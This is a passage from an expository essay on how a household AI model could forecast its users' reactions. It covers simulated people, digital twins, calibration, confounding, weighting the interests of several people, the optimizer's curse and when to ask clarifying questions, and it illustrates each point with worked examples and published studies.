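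Another proposal is to let people talk to a simulation of their future selves. Villiger doubts that this would help more than talking to a similar person who has had the experience. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, researchers at MIT tried such simulations with almost 200 people who faced difficult decisions. Some participants met three older versions of themselves, one of whom had followed a path suggested by the AI. About 20% of this group said they would choose that path, while fewer than 3% of a control group said they would choose a path they hadn't previously considered.

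The simulated selves described only positive futures, and nobody yet knows whether the participants will keep to their choices. The experiment shows that a vivid forecast can influence people, but not that the forecast is accurate. If the assistant let Ana talk to a cheerful simulation of herself living with her mother, the conversation might persuade her without reliably telling her what the arrangement would be like.

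Some philosophers accept that values may change and propose giving weights to the present and later ones. For one user, the expected-value rule then becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid k, a)\,\big[\alpha\, U_{\text{now}}(s) + (1-\alpha)\, U_{\text{later}}(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the user's present values. Suppose Ben would rate living with Ana's mother at 30 by his present values and at 75 after he had grown used to shared meals. He rates their current life at 60, and that wouldn't change if she stayed in her own home. Inviting her is better for him only if

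$$30\alpha + 75(1-\alpha) > 60,$$

which requires $\alpha$ to be below one third.

Villiger points out that better predictions can't determine this weight, because it depends on which values should count. Common ways of collecting ratings set it implicitly. If the assistant asks Ben before the move, his answer reflects only his present values, and $\alpha$ is 1. If it learns from what people like him report a year later, $\alpha$ is 0, and the assistant will favour changes that people come to accept even if they would have refused them beforehand.

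## Checking the forecasts against real people

Ana wants her mother to move in, and Ben is against it. Suppose Ana asks the assistant whether reading other families' accounts of living with a grandparent would change Ben's mind. The assistant could give a simulated Ben those accounts and see how he responds, but this helps only if simulated people change their minds when real people do.

### Opinions before and after reading Reddit comments

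*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) tested this directly. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They rated their agreement with a statement on each topic from −2 to 2, read three comments from Reddit, and rated it again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

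Six language models then simulated each participant. For each topic, each model received the person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and answers to a short personality test, along with the same three comments. The table shows how far the simulated second ratings were from the real ones.

| Model | Average difference (real minus simulated) | Average error per person |
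|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. The last column ignores the direction of each error, so nothing cancels. Only Llama had a statistically clear bias in one direction, but every model was wrong by well over half a step on a five-step scale.

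Real participants often kept their first opinion, and when they changed it, they sometimes changed it a lot. Simulated participants changed theirs more often but by less, and most models gave too few extreme opinions. A simulation of Ben would therefore probably show him softening his opinion a little after reading the accounts, when the real Ben might not change it at all. A simulation used to predict one person should at least do better than assuming that everyone keeps their first opinion, and a small average error doesn't prove that it does.

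The models also couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. Their average agreement with the participants' rankings was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. An assistant that used such a model to choose the most persuasive account for Ben would do about as well as if it chose at random.

The models needed the first rating. When they had to guess it from the other personal details, all six guessed badly, and their second ratings were then systematically wrong too. Pohl and colleagues tested three of the models without the demographic and personality details, and this made no consistent difference. The assistant would therefore learn more by asking Ben what he thinks now than by knowing his age, job and personality.

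Pohl and colleagues expect these errors to compound in longer simulations, as in other rollouts, and call this *simulation drift*. Their experiment covered only one round, so it did not test this. Newer models may do better, and larger models within a family generally had smaller errors. But the Reddit comments were public, so the models may have been trained on them and on people's reactions to them, which would make the simulations look better than they are.

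### A group's average and one person's answer

GPT-5 Mini's average was the closest to the real one, but its error per person was the second largest. The same thing can happen in a household. If Ana would rate a plan 80 and Ben would rate it 40, a model that predicts 40 for Ana and 80 for Ben gets the average exactly right but is off by 40 points for each of them.

This is acceptable for a polling company, which needs to know how many people hold an opinion but not which people. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system built for this purpose, which uses no interviews or records of individuals. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. A system like this could help a shop decide what to stock, but Ana's assistant can't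 use it to find out whether Ben will mind a guest.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) show how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They compared their simulations of particular Americans with a public survey from 2022, using 132 questions that both covered.

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers that would have to change to match the group | Individual answers predicted correctly |
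|---|---|---|
| Public survey | 7.1% | 56.3% |
| Simulations based on interviews and surveys | 10.6% | 71.8% |

The public survey described the group more accurately than the simulations did, but the only way to predict an individual's answer from it was to assume the most common one. The simulations predicted individuals much better. A personal assistant needs to predict individuals accurately because it acts for Ana and Ben, and its mistakes about them can't cancel out across a larger group.

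### Simulations of people who gave long interviews

Park and colleagues released their study in 2024 and have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. They recruited 1,052 US adults, each of whom spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and views. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American life and attitudes), a personality test, five games played for real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview so the researchers could measure how consistently people answer the same questions.

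The simulations then had to predict each person's survey answers. If a simulation used other answers from the same survey as background, the researchers left out the question it had to predict.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer among the participants | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
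| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations predicted people's answers 92% as accurately as people repeated their own, up from the 85% that *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* cites for an earlier version. These ratios make the simulations look better than they are, because always giving the most common answer already scores 75%. A better measure is how much of the gap between 75% and 100% a simulation closes. The best one closed about two thirds of it, which is still a good result.

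Removing a random 80% of each two-hour interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An open model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' interviews and answers reached 75.2%.

However, the interviews didn't help predict what people did in games that involved sharing money with other players, trusting them or cooperating with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with only demographic details, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's choices weren't random, since they differed from their own choices two weeks later by only 0.21. An assistant might therefore learn Ben's opinions from years of messages and still predict poorly how he will treat Ana's mother. This is uncertain because people may behave differently with their families than with strangers in a game.

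The simulations were also too consistent. When asked the same question twice, the interview-based ones gave the same answer 96% of the time, while people did so 80% of the time. Asking a simulated Ben the same question 50 times would therefore make the answer look more certain than it is.

These results come from a careful study with some of the best data available, but three of its authors have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of people.

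### Digital twins

Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for building digital twins, and it contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Early twins based on this data predicted 72% of answers correctly, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

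*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) then reported a much larger test on the same people, with an analysis plan registered in advance. It found five distortions:

- The twins were too similar to one another.
- They leaned towards stereotypes of the groups that people belonged to.
- They represented some groups better than others.
- They had ideological biases.
- They behaved more rationally than people do.

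The first of these is the most serious for a personal assistant, because a twin of Ben that behaves like anybody else adds nothing. Park and colleagues checked for this by comparing their simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographic details agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. Those based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%. So detailed personal information largely fixed the problem, at least for survey answers.

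Even a high score for individuals can be misleading. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes two correlations. The first is calculated across people on a single question, and shows whether people who score higher have digital twins who also score higher. The second is calculated across many questions for a single person, and shows whether the twin reproduces that person's pattern of high and low answers.

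The second can be high even for a twin that has no personal information about Ben. If nearly everyone rates themselves as more agreeable than anxious, a twin that predicts this pattern for Ben will usually be right. In Park and colleagues' personality test, simulations based on demographic details had a correlation of 0.73 with people's own patterns, but their errors were as large as if they had predicted the average for everyone. The assistant should therefore compare any forecast about Ben with a forecast for a typical person, and trust the personal one only if it is more accurate.

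### Simulated customers and real ones

In the studies above, people answered questions. Conversations with an assistant are closer to what Ana and Ben would experience, and researchers often test assistants on simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues checked this practice in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a separate paper from the one that introduced S³AP. They had 451 people take the place of the simulated users.

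Participants played customers with requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and talked to a customer-service agent based on GPT-5.2. Thirty-one language models also played the customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. If Ana's assistant rehearsed a difficult conversation with relatives simulated in this way, it would be poorly prepared for her brother's one-word replies.

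Language models also misjudged what the conversations were like. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more humanlike than the people who had talked to it did, by 55% of the rating scale, and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. This is direct evidence that an LLM judge can't simply replace a person's own report of their experience. In a small test with GPT-5 Mini, instructing the simulated customers to behave more like the real ones made some habits more realistic but lowered their overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

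The gap between results with simulated users and with real people depends on who the people are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used similar shopping tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers grouped 18 tasks by how often an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded with simulated users, then measured how far its success rate with real people differed. Among Americans, the average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Correcting forecasts by the average error across all users would therefore leave them wrong for many people.

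Some of these gaps may be due to chance. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in five simulated attempts. Seshadri and colleagues treat this as an underestimate by the simulation. But an agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time, so five failures don't show that it can't do a task. Chance doesn't explain why the gap was larger for one dialect than for the other, because both groups did the same tasks.

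Simulations can still be useful if they improve how an assistant treats real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained small assistants on conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with an ordinary language model playing the user did no better than the untrained one, winning 50.6% of comparisons. An assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58.1%.

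Larger role-playing models didn't produce better assistants in an automated test, but larger models trained on real messages did. This suggests that real data matters more than general ability. But real data isn't enough by itself. Four specialised models, most of them trained to imitate users or people, did badly in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, where they had trouble following detailed instructions about what the customer wanted. A simulation that works for ordinary chat may need to be tested again before an assistant uses it for family negotiations.

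### Calibration and the Brier score

The assistant also has to check its probabilities. Before it writes to Ben, it could record a forecast such as "There's a 70% chance Ben will agree by eight this evening", and later record whether he did. The forecast has to be specific and written down beforehand, because a vague one such as "he'll probably come round" can seem right whatever happens.

The assistant can then grade each forecast with the Brier score, the squared penalty that Zhang and colleagues used in training, where lower is better. If Ben agrees, a forecast of 0.9 scores $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$ and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If he refuses, they score 0.81 and 0.36. The more confident forecast scores better when it is right but much worse when it is wrong, so the assistant should average the scores of many forecasts.

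Calibration is a different test, and a forecast can pass it and still be almost useless. Suppose Ben agrees to 60% of requests. An assistant that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell a good moment to ask from a bad one. Another assistant says 90% for half the requests and 30% for the other half. If both rates are right, it is equally well calibrated, but its average Brier score is 0.15, which is better than the first assistant's 0.24.

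A standard formula separates the two qualities:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

*Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it isn't. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the event happens overall. In the example, both assistants have an uncertainty of 0.24 and a miscalibration of zero. The first has a resolution of zero and the second has a resolution of 0.09, which accounts for the second's better score.

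Park and colleagues found the same difference in their simulations of 200 participants. Every kind they tested was well calibrated, but those given only demographic details were hardly more informative than the overall distribution of answers. They improved the Brier score by 3% over that baseline, while simulations based on interviews and surveys improved it by 28%. This is encouraging for predicting survey answers, but DSWM, which forecasts replies in conversations, has no such test with people.

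One household produces little data for these checks. If the assistant makes 20 forecasts of 70% and is perfectly calibrated, the event could easily happen anywhere between 10 and 18 times. The assistant would need about 320 forecasts to measure the true rate to within five percentage points, and Ben's behavior might change while it collects them. Combining Ana's and Ben's results would give more data but could hide a problem, since 70% forecasts that come true 90% of the time for Ana and 50% of the time for Ben can average out to 70%.

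### The action the assistant didn't take

Even perfect calibration doesn't show that the assistant knows what its actions change. It can check its forecast for the message it sent, but it never finds out how Ben would have answered a different one. In Diplomacy, by contrast, researchers could run the rules again with different orders.

Past records seem to offer a way round this, because Ana and Ben have done different things on different evenings. Suppose the assistant has notes on 300 evenings and uses them to estimate whether suggesting an apology helps. But Ana and Ben mostly apologise after quarrels.

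| | Good evenings with an apology | Good evenings without one |
|---|---|---|
| After a quarrel | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| On a quiet day | 18 of 20 (90%) | 153 of 180 (85%) |
| All evenings | 50 of 100 (50%) | 157 of 200 (78.5%) |

An apology goes with a better evening both after quarrels and on quiet days. Apologies look harmful when all evenings are counted together because 80 of the 100 apologies followed quarrels, and evenings after quarrels tend to be bad anyway. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. The quarrel is a *confounder* because it affects both the apology and the evening.

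A model trained on these notes without the quarrels would predict a good evening 50% of the time after an apology and 78.5% of the time otherwise. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated on the notes, but an assistant that relied on them would advise Ben never to apologise.

### What adjustment, chance and trials can add

If the assistant has recorded the quarrels, it can adjust for them. It works out the success rate separately for each kind of day, then weights the results by how common each kind is:

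$$P(\text{good} \mid do(a)) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{good} \mid a, c)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $c$ is the kind of day, and $do(a)$ means that someone chooses the action for every evening, whatever kind of day it was. A third of the evenings followed quarrels, so the adjusted rate is about 73% with apologies and 63% without. After a quarrel, the assistant should use only the figures for evenings that followed quarrels, where an apology adds 20 percentage points.

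That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 20 evenings without an apology. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 40 points. The adjustment also accounts only for things the assistant has recorded. If Ana and Ben apologise after small quarrels and go to bed angry after serious ones, and the assistant hasn't recorded how serious each quarrel was, the estimate will count the effect of a small quarrel as an effect of the apology.

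Adjusting for more things can make an estimate less accurate. If an apology helps mainly because Ana and Ben then eat together, comparing only evenings on which they ate together would hide most of the benefit. The assistant should adjust for what happened before the action and leave out the action's consequences. It also needs examples of both choices, because it can't learn what happens without an apology if every quarrel ended with one.

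Accidents sometimes provide a fairer comparison. Suppose the assistant normally reminds Ben to make up after a quarrel, but a fault stops some reminders at random. With a reminder, he apologises 80% of the time and 36% of evenings are good. Without one, he apologises 40% of the time and 28% are good. If the reminder affects the evening only by making an apology more likely, the estimated effect of an apology is

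$$\frac{0.36 - 0.28}{0.80 - 0.40} = 0.20,$$

or 20 percentage points. This method, called *instrumental variables*, can work even if the assistant doesn't know how serious each quarrel was. But the fault must have no other effect on the evening. If it also stopped Ben's message saying he would be late, the estimate would be wrong. One household would also rarely have enough faults to measure such a small difference, and the result would apply only to evenings when a reminder could change what Ben did.

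A randomised trial uses chance to choose the action, as when researchers randomly assigned London commuters to talk to a stranger or not. This tends to balance out other differences, such as how serious a quarrel is, including those that nobody recorded. With the users' agreement, an assistant could randomise small choices, such as whether to send Ben a reminder at lunch or in the evening. If he replied to 60% of reminders at one time and 80% at the other, about 160 days would usually be enough to detect the difference.

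A trial of apologies would also need about 160 quarrels to reliably detect an increase from 20% to 40%. At one quarrel a fortnight, this would take more than six years, during which the relationship would surely change. An apology after one quarrel may also affect the next, making it harder to compare quarrels with and without an apology. And few people would want a coin toss to decide whether their partner apologizes, because the apology would hardly be sincere.

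A trial with thousands of households could finish much sooner, but it would measure an average effect. An average gain of 10 points could mean that every household gains 10, or that half gain 30 and half lose 10. Comparing types of household can help distinguish these cases, but no trial shows what would have happened to Ana and Ben under both choices on the same evening.

Simulated people can make both choices on the same evening, which makes them attractive for this problem. However, Park and colleagues found that they exaggerate the difference. In the five psychology experiments, the typical effect was 4.9 times as large in simulations based on interviews and surveys as in the real participants. The simulations separated larger effects from smaller ones well, but five experiments are too few to show that this is reliable.

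The same simulations did badly at predicting which groups would respond differently. They showed 12 differences between subgroups, such as older and younger people, but the real participants showed no clear difference in 11 of those cases. Some of those 11 may be real differences that the study was too small to detect. Until larger trials confirm such differences, an assistant has little reason to trust a simulation that predicts an apology will work for most couples but not for Ana and Ben.

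The assistant could combine the results of a large trial with its own notes. Suppose the trial finds an average gain of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 between households. Its notes on Ana and Ben suggest a gain of 20 after quarrels, with a standard error of about 10.5. Weighting each figure by its precision gives an estimate of about 15. As the notes grow, the estimate will depend more on Ana and Ben and less on other couples. But more notes won't remove a bias in them. If the couple apologise only after small quarrels, the estimate will gradually move towards the wrong answer.

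## Choosing an action when the forecasts are uncertain

The expected-value rule doesn't determine how much each person's experience should count. The assistant also has to allow for forecast errors, because the forecast for the action that looks best is often too optimistic.

### Whose experience counts

For the mother's first request, to stay this weekend, the assistant might forecast the following experiences, on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

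| Action | Ana | Ben | Ana's mother | Total for all three | Total for the two users | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9 | 2 | 10 | 21 | 11 | 2 |
| Decline | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Propose another weekend | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Accepting has the highest total for all three, by one point. Another weekend has the highest total for the users, and is also the result of a rule that picks the action whose lowest score is highest. All three rules use the same forecasts, so more accurate forecasting wouldn't remove the disagreement.

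One argument for adding up everyone's scores is that a good weekend for Ana's mother matters as much as a good weekend for anyone else. Another is mathematical, and rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Under the theorem, when people agree on the probabilities, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

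The theorem doesn't supply the weights, though, and all three actions in the table are Pareto-optimal. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1 and her mother has a weight of $w$, accepting beats another weekend when

$$11 + 10w > 14 + 6w,$$

which requires $w$ to be above 0.75.

An assistant that works for Ana and Ben might reasonably give her mother less weight than that. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent must stay loyal to the person it represents, because the other party may have opposing interests and may use pressure or flattery to get concessions. One of its examples is an agent that negotiates with a vendor for a company. Ana's mother is not like a vendor, and if the assistant gave her no weight, it would cancel her visit at the last minute for a tiny gain to Ben. The mother's happiness would still count indirectly, because Ana's 9 probably includes Ana's pleasure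 at making her mother happy. Giving the mother full weight may therefore count part of her happiness twice.

Choosing the plan that is best for the worst-off person protects Ben from a plan that makes his weekend worse so that everyone else's is pleasant. The philosopher John Rawls defended a related principle for the basic institutions of a society, but in a household the rule can be extreme. It ranks a plan worth 6 to everyone above one worth 5 to Ben and 10 each to Ana and her mother, so one point for Ben outweighs a total of eight points for the other two.

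Multiplying the scores, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining, is a compromise, because one very low score pulls down the product. Accepting gets 180, declining 64 and another weekend 294. The product also avoids part of the problem Villiger raised about converting one person's values into another's. If Ben used a larger scale that doubled all his scores, another weekend would then have the highest total, but the order of the products would stay the same. The product still depends on what each person means by zero.

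### Users who exaggerate or disagree about the facts

Users who know the rule may stop giving honest scores. If the assistant chooses by the total for all three people, Ben could report 0 instead of 2 for accepting. The total for accepting would fall to 19, and he would get the other weekend. The worst-off rule can be manipulated in the same way. If Ana's mother claims that another weekend is worth only 1 to her and a refusal 0, the assistant would accept, because the lowest score for accepting is Ben's honest 2.

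Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting also apply to a machine that serves several people, so some of those people may try to mislead it. They study a setting in which people first make choices for themselves, and the machine then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. To mislead the machine in this setting, a person has to choose something worse for themselves. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people's choices reveal their preferences if those people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions.

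This suggests that the assistant should learn from the choices Ben makes when he plans weekends himself, as well as from the scores he reports. If he often invites Ana's mother to Sunday lunch, he probably doesn't mind her visits. But the more of the family's planning the assistant takes over, the fewer of these choices it will see.

Ana and Ben may also disagree about what will happen. Critch and Russell show that a fixed weighted sum can then be worse for someone than another policy would be. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects

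$$0.9 \times 30 = 27,$$

which is better than the 20 from sharing. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this bet. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to shift weight over time towards the person whose beliefs better predict what the robot observes.

That would be a strange way to run a household. The cake provides 30 points of value whatever its colour, when sharing it would have provided 40. And if Ana were better than Ben at predicting how visits go, the assistant would gradually care less about Ben's weekends. The result also assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Ana and Ben can usually tell each other what they know, and once their beliefs match, Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights applies again.

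Current language models have trouble even when someone else has set the priorities. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the problem as maximising a weighted sum of users' utilities while obeying strict rules about whose instructions come first and who may see which information. They tested 26 models on workplace tasks with explicit rules and simulated users. The models followed instructions much less reliably when users' requests conflicted, and leaked more private information as conversations went on. When arranging meetings, they sometimes settled on a time prematurely.

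Yang and colleagues do not settle which weights would be fair. They also warn that a model without an explicit rule may favour whoever writes most assertively. So Ana and Ben would do better to agree on a rule and tell the assistant than to let it infer one from their messages.

### Why the best forecast is usually too high

Whatever rule the assistant uses, it picks the action with the highest forecast. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who chooses this way should expect to be disappointed, even if each forecast is right on average. Suppose four actions would each really be worth 50, and the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest forecast will be about 60 on average, or about 65 with ten such actions, but the chosen action will still be worth 50.

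The choice does no harm here, because all the actions are equally good, but it does harm if a better option was available. Suppose doing nothing is certain to be worth 55. The assistant should then do nothing, but at least one of the four forecasts will be above 55 about 77% of the time. With ten actions, this rises to 98%. An assistant that considers more actions is therefore more likely to find one that looks better than doing nothing but is actually worse.

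Real differences between the actions reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it. If three actions are really worth 40, 50 and 60 on the scale used here, the highest forecast overstates the value of the chosen action by 5.4 points on average, and the assistant would pick the best action 73% of the time. The 5.4 figure is based on Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, which had given the equivalent of 2.2.

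The same thing happens to language-model agents that try to improve a program by testing changes and keeping the one that scores best. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) notes that the highest-scoring change is the one with the luckiest measurement error, so an agent that chooses only by score can make the program worse. The overrated plans in Diplomacy may partly have the same cause.

### Shrinking the forecasts

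The usual correction is the same precision weighting that combined a large trial with the assistant's notes on apologies. It moves each forecast towards a *prior*, an estimate of what actions of this kind are generally worth. If the true values of such actions have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a forecast $x$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrected forecast is

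$$\tilde{x} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu).$$

Suppose family plans are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The assistant forecasts 70 for a surprise party for Ana's mother and 64 for a quiet dinner with her. The party depends on many people, so its forecast has an error of 20, while the dinner's has an error of 5. The corrected forecasts are

$$50 + \tfrac{100}{500} \times 20 = 54 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50 + \tfrac{100}{125} \times 14 \approx 61,$$

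so the assistant should suggest the dinner. If both forecasts were equally unreliable, shrinking would lower them without changing their order. It could still show that neither plan was better than doing nothing.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to randomised experiments. People who select the experiments with the largest measured effects will overestimate those effects, so the paper shrinks the estimates towards priors derived from data.

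Shrinking fails if the assistant misjudges its own errors. If it believed the party forecast had an error of 5, it would shrink the 70 only to 66 and choose the party. The prior can also be wrong for an unusual event. Suppose Ana's mother is about to meet her first grandchild, a visit worth 90. With an error of 10, even an accurate forecast of 90 shrinks to 70, and the assistant might give up the visit for something ordinary.

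Errors that all the forecasts share are harder to correct. If the simulated relatives are too agreeable, every plan that involves relatives may look 15 points better than it is. Shrinking these forecasts towards their own average does not remove the 15-point error. The prior should therefore come from how people rated past events, so that the assistant can at least notice that family plans usually turn out worse than it predicts.

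The assistant can also choose a plan using one set of simulations and then estimate that plan's value with a fresh set. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the choice doesn't inflate the new estimate. Any error in the world model will still affect both sets.

### When asking first is best

Suppose accepting the mother's request is worth 20 if Ben is free and 10 if he isn't, with equal probability, and proposing another weekend is worth 14. Accepting at once has an expected value of 15. If the assistant asks Ben first, it can accept when he is free and propose another weekend when he isn't. If asking costs 1, this is worth

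$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 14 - 1 = 16.$$

Ben's answer is worth 2 points, so the assistant should ask him if the drawbacks of asking amount to less than that. If another weekend were worth only 9 points, the assistant would accept no matter what Ben said, so it would have no reason to ask him.

The answer also has to be reliable. If Ben's answer is correct only 80% of the time, because he sometimes says "fine" when he means no, asking is worth 15, the same as accepting at once. The assistant might get a more useful answer by asking whether he has to work this weekend than by asking whether he minds a guest.

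*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that makes this calculation. REVOIR keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants. For a possible question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights for each one, and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks only if that estimate, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the estimated value of acting now. Other methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty the most, which may be one whose answers wouldn't change the action.

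In tests on household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions. In a separate task about answering ambiguous questions, users could easily correct the assistant after it acted, and REVOIR often estimated that asking first had no advantage. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly and tended to ask less the more they reasoned.

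*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, its method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

### Finding the question that matters

A fact can affect the outcome and still not be worth asking about, because it doesn't change which action is best. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory that blends sweets. The true price of glucose syrup is higher than the factory's records show, which reduces the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so the planner should ask about that price.

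The Ask2Decide benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as arranging delivery routes and staff rotas. An operator knows facts that are missing from the records, and a program calculates the value of learning each one. It finds the plan that does least badly when the planner doesn't know whether the fact is true, then measures how far that plan can fall short of the best one. If the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the fact's value is zero. Some facts with no value closely resemble useful ones. In one task, the best plan depends on when one vehicle must return but not on when another must.

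The four language models that Tang and colleagues tested were only slightly better at uncovering facts that changed the plan than facts that didn't. Depending on the model, they uncovered 39–52% of the former and 32–41% of the latter. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. The models could therefore plan fairly well when given the facts, but didn't find out much of what they needed to know.

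How useful a question is can also depend on the answers to other questions. In one task, a limit on how long passengers may ride made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the planner knew the other facts. Whether Ana's mother can manage stairs may not matter until the assistant learns that the only restaurant with a free table is upstairs. An assistant that evaluates one question at a time could miss this.

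Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, while an ordinary simulated operator did so in 7%. So if Ben rejects a plan with "that won't work", the assistant should ask why before it tries another.

### Asking people or imagining their point of view

Instead of asking Ben, the assistant could simulate him. People often do something similar when they imagine themselves in another person's place, and *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether this makes them more accurate. Of 336 people who read about the tests beforehand, 68% expected that it would. Across 25 experiments on tasks such as reading facial expressions and predicting a partner's preferences, it made people slightly less accurate overall (*d* = −0.23).

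The last experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted how much the other agreed with 20 statements, on a scale from −3 to 3. The couples had been together for ten years on average. Some predictors used any method they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

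| Method | Average error | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's point of view | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking improved predictions only for the statements that the couple discussed, probably because the researchers had chosen unrelated statements. The test was also easy for those who asked, because they had just heard the answers. Even so, the others were almost as confident. Ana may likewise feel sure that she knows what Ben thinks and see no need for the assistant to ask him.

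Eyal and colleagues conclude that understanding another person better requires new information about them. Simulating Ben a hundred times doesn't provide any, because every simulation uses information the assistant already has. A language model may use that information better than a person would, but the experiments didn't test this. Asking people also has limits, because they may be less frank about a mother-in-law than about the consumer opinions in the experiment.

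### Protection against what the forecast leaves out

The assistant can do all these calculations correctly and still cause harm that its world model doesn't represent. One protection is a *hard limit*, which rules out an action however good its forecast is. If the assistant instead subtracted 20 points from any plan that reveals Ben's trouble at work, it would still choose such a plan if its forecast was 25 points above the others before the penalty. The optimizer's curse makes this mistake more likely, because choosing the plan with the highest forecast favors plans whose forecasts are exaggerated.

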